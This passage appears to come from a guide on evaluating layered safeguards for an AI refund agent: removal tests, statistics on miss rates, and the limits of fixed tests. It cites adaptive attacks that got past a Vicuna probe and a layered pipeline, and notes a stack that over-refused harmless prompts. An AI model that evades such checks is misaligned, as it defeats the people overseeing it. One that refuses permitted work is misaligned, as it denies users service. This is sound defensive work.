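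4. Run the assembled stack on the same cases, in its deployed order. Comparing the results with the table from step 3 reveals how the layers affect each other. The stack around Vicuna, for instance, refused far more harmless prompts than its layers had when tested separately.

5. Remove each layer in turn and run the cases again. The shop should count both the new misses and the false refusals that disappear.

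6. Disable each service in turn. It is worth cutting the connection, then delaying the reply past the time limit, and finally returning a reply that the harness can't use. Each time, the stack should fail open or closed as the shop intended, and the log should show that a verdict was missing.

7. Repeat the test after any change to a model, prompt, rule or setting. Even an unchanged version name is no guarantee of unchanged results. Two collections of verdicts from a judge recorded as Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48 and 72 of the same 560 dangerous actions.

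Small details of step 3 can change the results. When Yang had judges assess actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, about one verdict in ten changed, so the test should send cases the way the live system does. The prompt must also leave out notes written for the testers. The DeepSeek judge missed seven of the cloud actions when it received only the action, and none when it also received a person's description of the case.

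Two people at the shop should label each case separately, because reviewers can disagree about which actions are risky. When Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Cases on which the two people disagree should go in a separate group, because a layer's answer that is wrong by one person's label may match the other's.

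The shop should also test its reviewers by adding a few invented bad refunds to their normal queue. Bunn notes that guards always know when an exercise is taking place, which makes them more alert than usual. The test will better reflect the reviewers' usual performance if they don't know which cases are invented.

#### Reading the removal test

Suppose the shop runs 300 harmful refund requests through three of its layers, and the full stack misses 24.

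| Layer | Harmful requests it misses alone | Misses by the stack without it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party filter | 60 | 36 | 12 |
| Framework guard | 90 | 54 | 30 |
| Gateway | 150 | 24 | 0 |

The filter misses the fewest harmful requests, but the framework guard blocks more than twice as many that the other layers all miss. The gateway blocks half of the harmful requests but adds no protection, because the other two layers catch everything it does.

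Before cancelling the gateway, the shop should check whether enough of the test cases involved users without permission to issue refunds, since handling those users is the gateway's main job. The shop should also repeat the test after dropping one layer and before dropping another. If two filters catch exactly the same requests, the stack does equally well without either one, so both appear useless, but removing both would let those requests through.

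### How many cases the test needs

A test that finds no misses can still leave room for a fairly high miss rate. If the true joint miss rate is p, and the n test cases are independent, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. In Yang's first set of actions, the rule layer paired with any one judge had no joint misses among 129 dangerous actions. That sounds perfect, but it is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.3%. (It is also a generous test, because the same actions had served to tune the rules.)

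The table shows roughly how many harmful cases the shop needs to show that its miss rate is below a given level.

| Misses found | To show a rate below 1% | To show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A good stack can fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. The shop should therefore plan for more cases than the minimum and decide on the number in advance. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks good.

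All of these cases must be harmful. The shop receives about 50 fraudulent requests a month, so collecting 3,000 real ones would take five years. It will have to write most of them, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 ideas would count as much closer to 30 cases than to 3,000. For a small shop, showing a rate below 1% is probably the realistic goal.

Legitimate cases are easier to find because nearly all of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests are honest. If the stack wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 legitimate requests, the 95% interval for the false refusal rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%.

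Measuring what one layer adds takes the most cases, because only the cases that the other layers miss are informative. The gateway in the example caught none of the 24 requests that got past the filter and the framework guard. That sample is so small that the gateway's long-run catch rate on such requests could still be as high as 12%. A better stack misses fewer requests, so the same measurement takes many more cases.

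### Why a fixed test says little about an opponent who adapts

These calculations treat the test cases as a fair sample of what the stack will face. That is reasonable for an agent's own mistakes and for careless fraud, but someone trying to get past the stack chooses which cases it faces and will keep looking for one that works.

Repeated attempts help an attacker even if they learn nothing from each refusal. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 5% over 50 attempts and 63% over 1,000. An attacker who does learn from refusals should need fewer attempts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, a result that a supplier could have published in good faith, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that a program had adapted to it.

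In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a layered pipeline on a set of harmful requests. The pipeline stopped every standard attack, but an attack designed for layered pipelines succeeded on 71% of the requests.

A larger fixed test doesn't solve this, because even 30,000 cases would all be written in advance. The shop needs testers who can see that a request has failed and try something else. Their result means little without a description of who they were and how long they had. Similarly, Bunn points out that a guard force that easily defeats three attackers may be hopeless against ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify an opponent, called the design basis threat, that a plant must be able to defeat. The shop could specify, for example, a customer with no technical training and 50 attempts, and then hire someone to play that customer.

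If the testers find nothing, the shop knows only that these testers found nothing in the time they had. Likewise, when nothing got past the full stack on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed did not claim a miss rate of zero, but reported that they had found no successful attack within the search budget.

### The case that stacks are still worth having

Defenders of layering can reply that few companies face such an opponent. Most of the shop's bad refunds will come from an agent that misreads an order or a customer who exaggerates the damage, and neither is searching for a gap in the stack. A fixed test is a fair guide to those cases, and a layer that catches even half of what the others miss may easily pay for itself. The pipeline of McKenzie and colleagues stopped all the standard attacks on one set of requests.

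Extra layers can also make deliberate misuse harder. If a stack lets through 3% of attempts, an attacker needs 33 attempts on average to succeed, compared with 200 if it lets through 0.5%. This matters most when failed attempts are penalized. If the shop suspends an account after three refusals, the chance of success per account falls from about 9% to 1.5%. Johnston also thinks that layers can deter thieves by making a target look hard, and that they are sometimes the only option when no single measure works well, as with tamper-evident packaging.

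The reply is convincing for refunds of $180, where an occasional loss is tolerable. It is weaker where a single successful attack would be a disaster, or where an attacker who may need 200 attempts to find a method can share it with others, who may then need only one.
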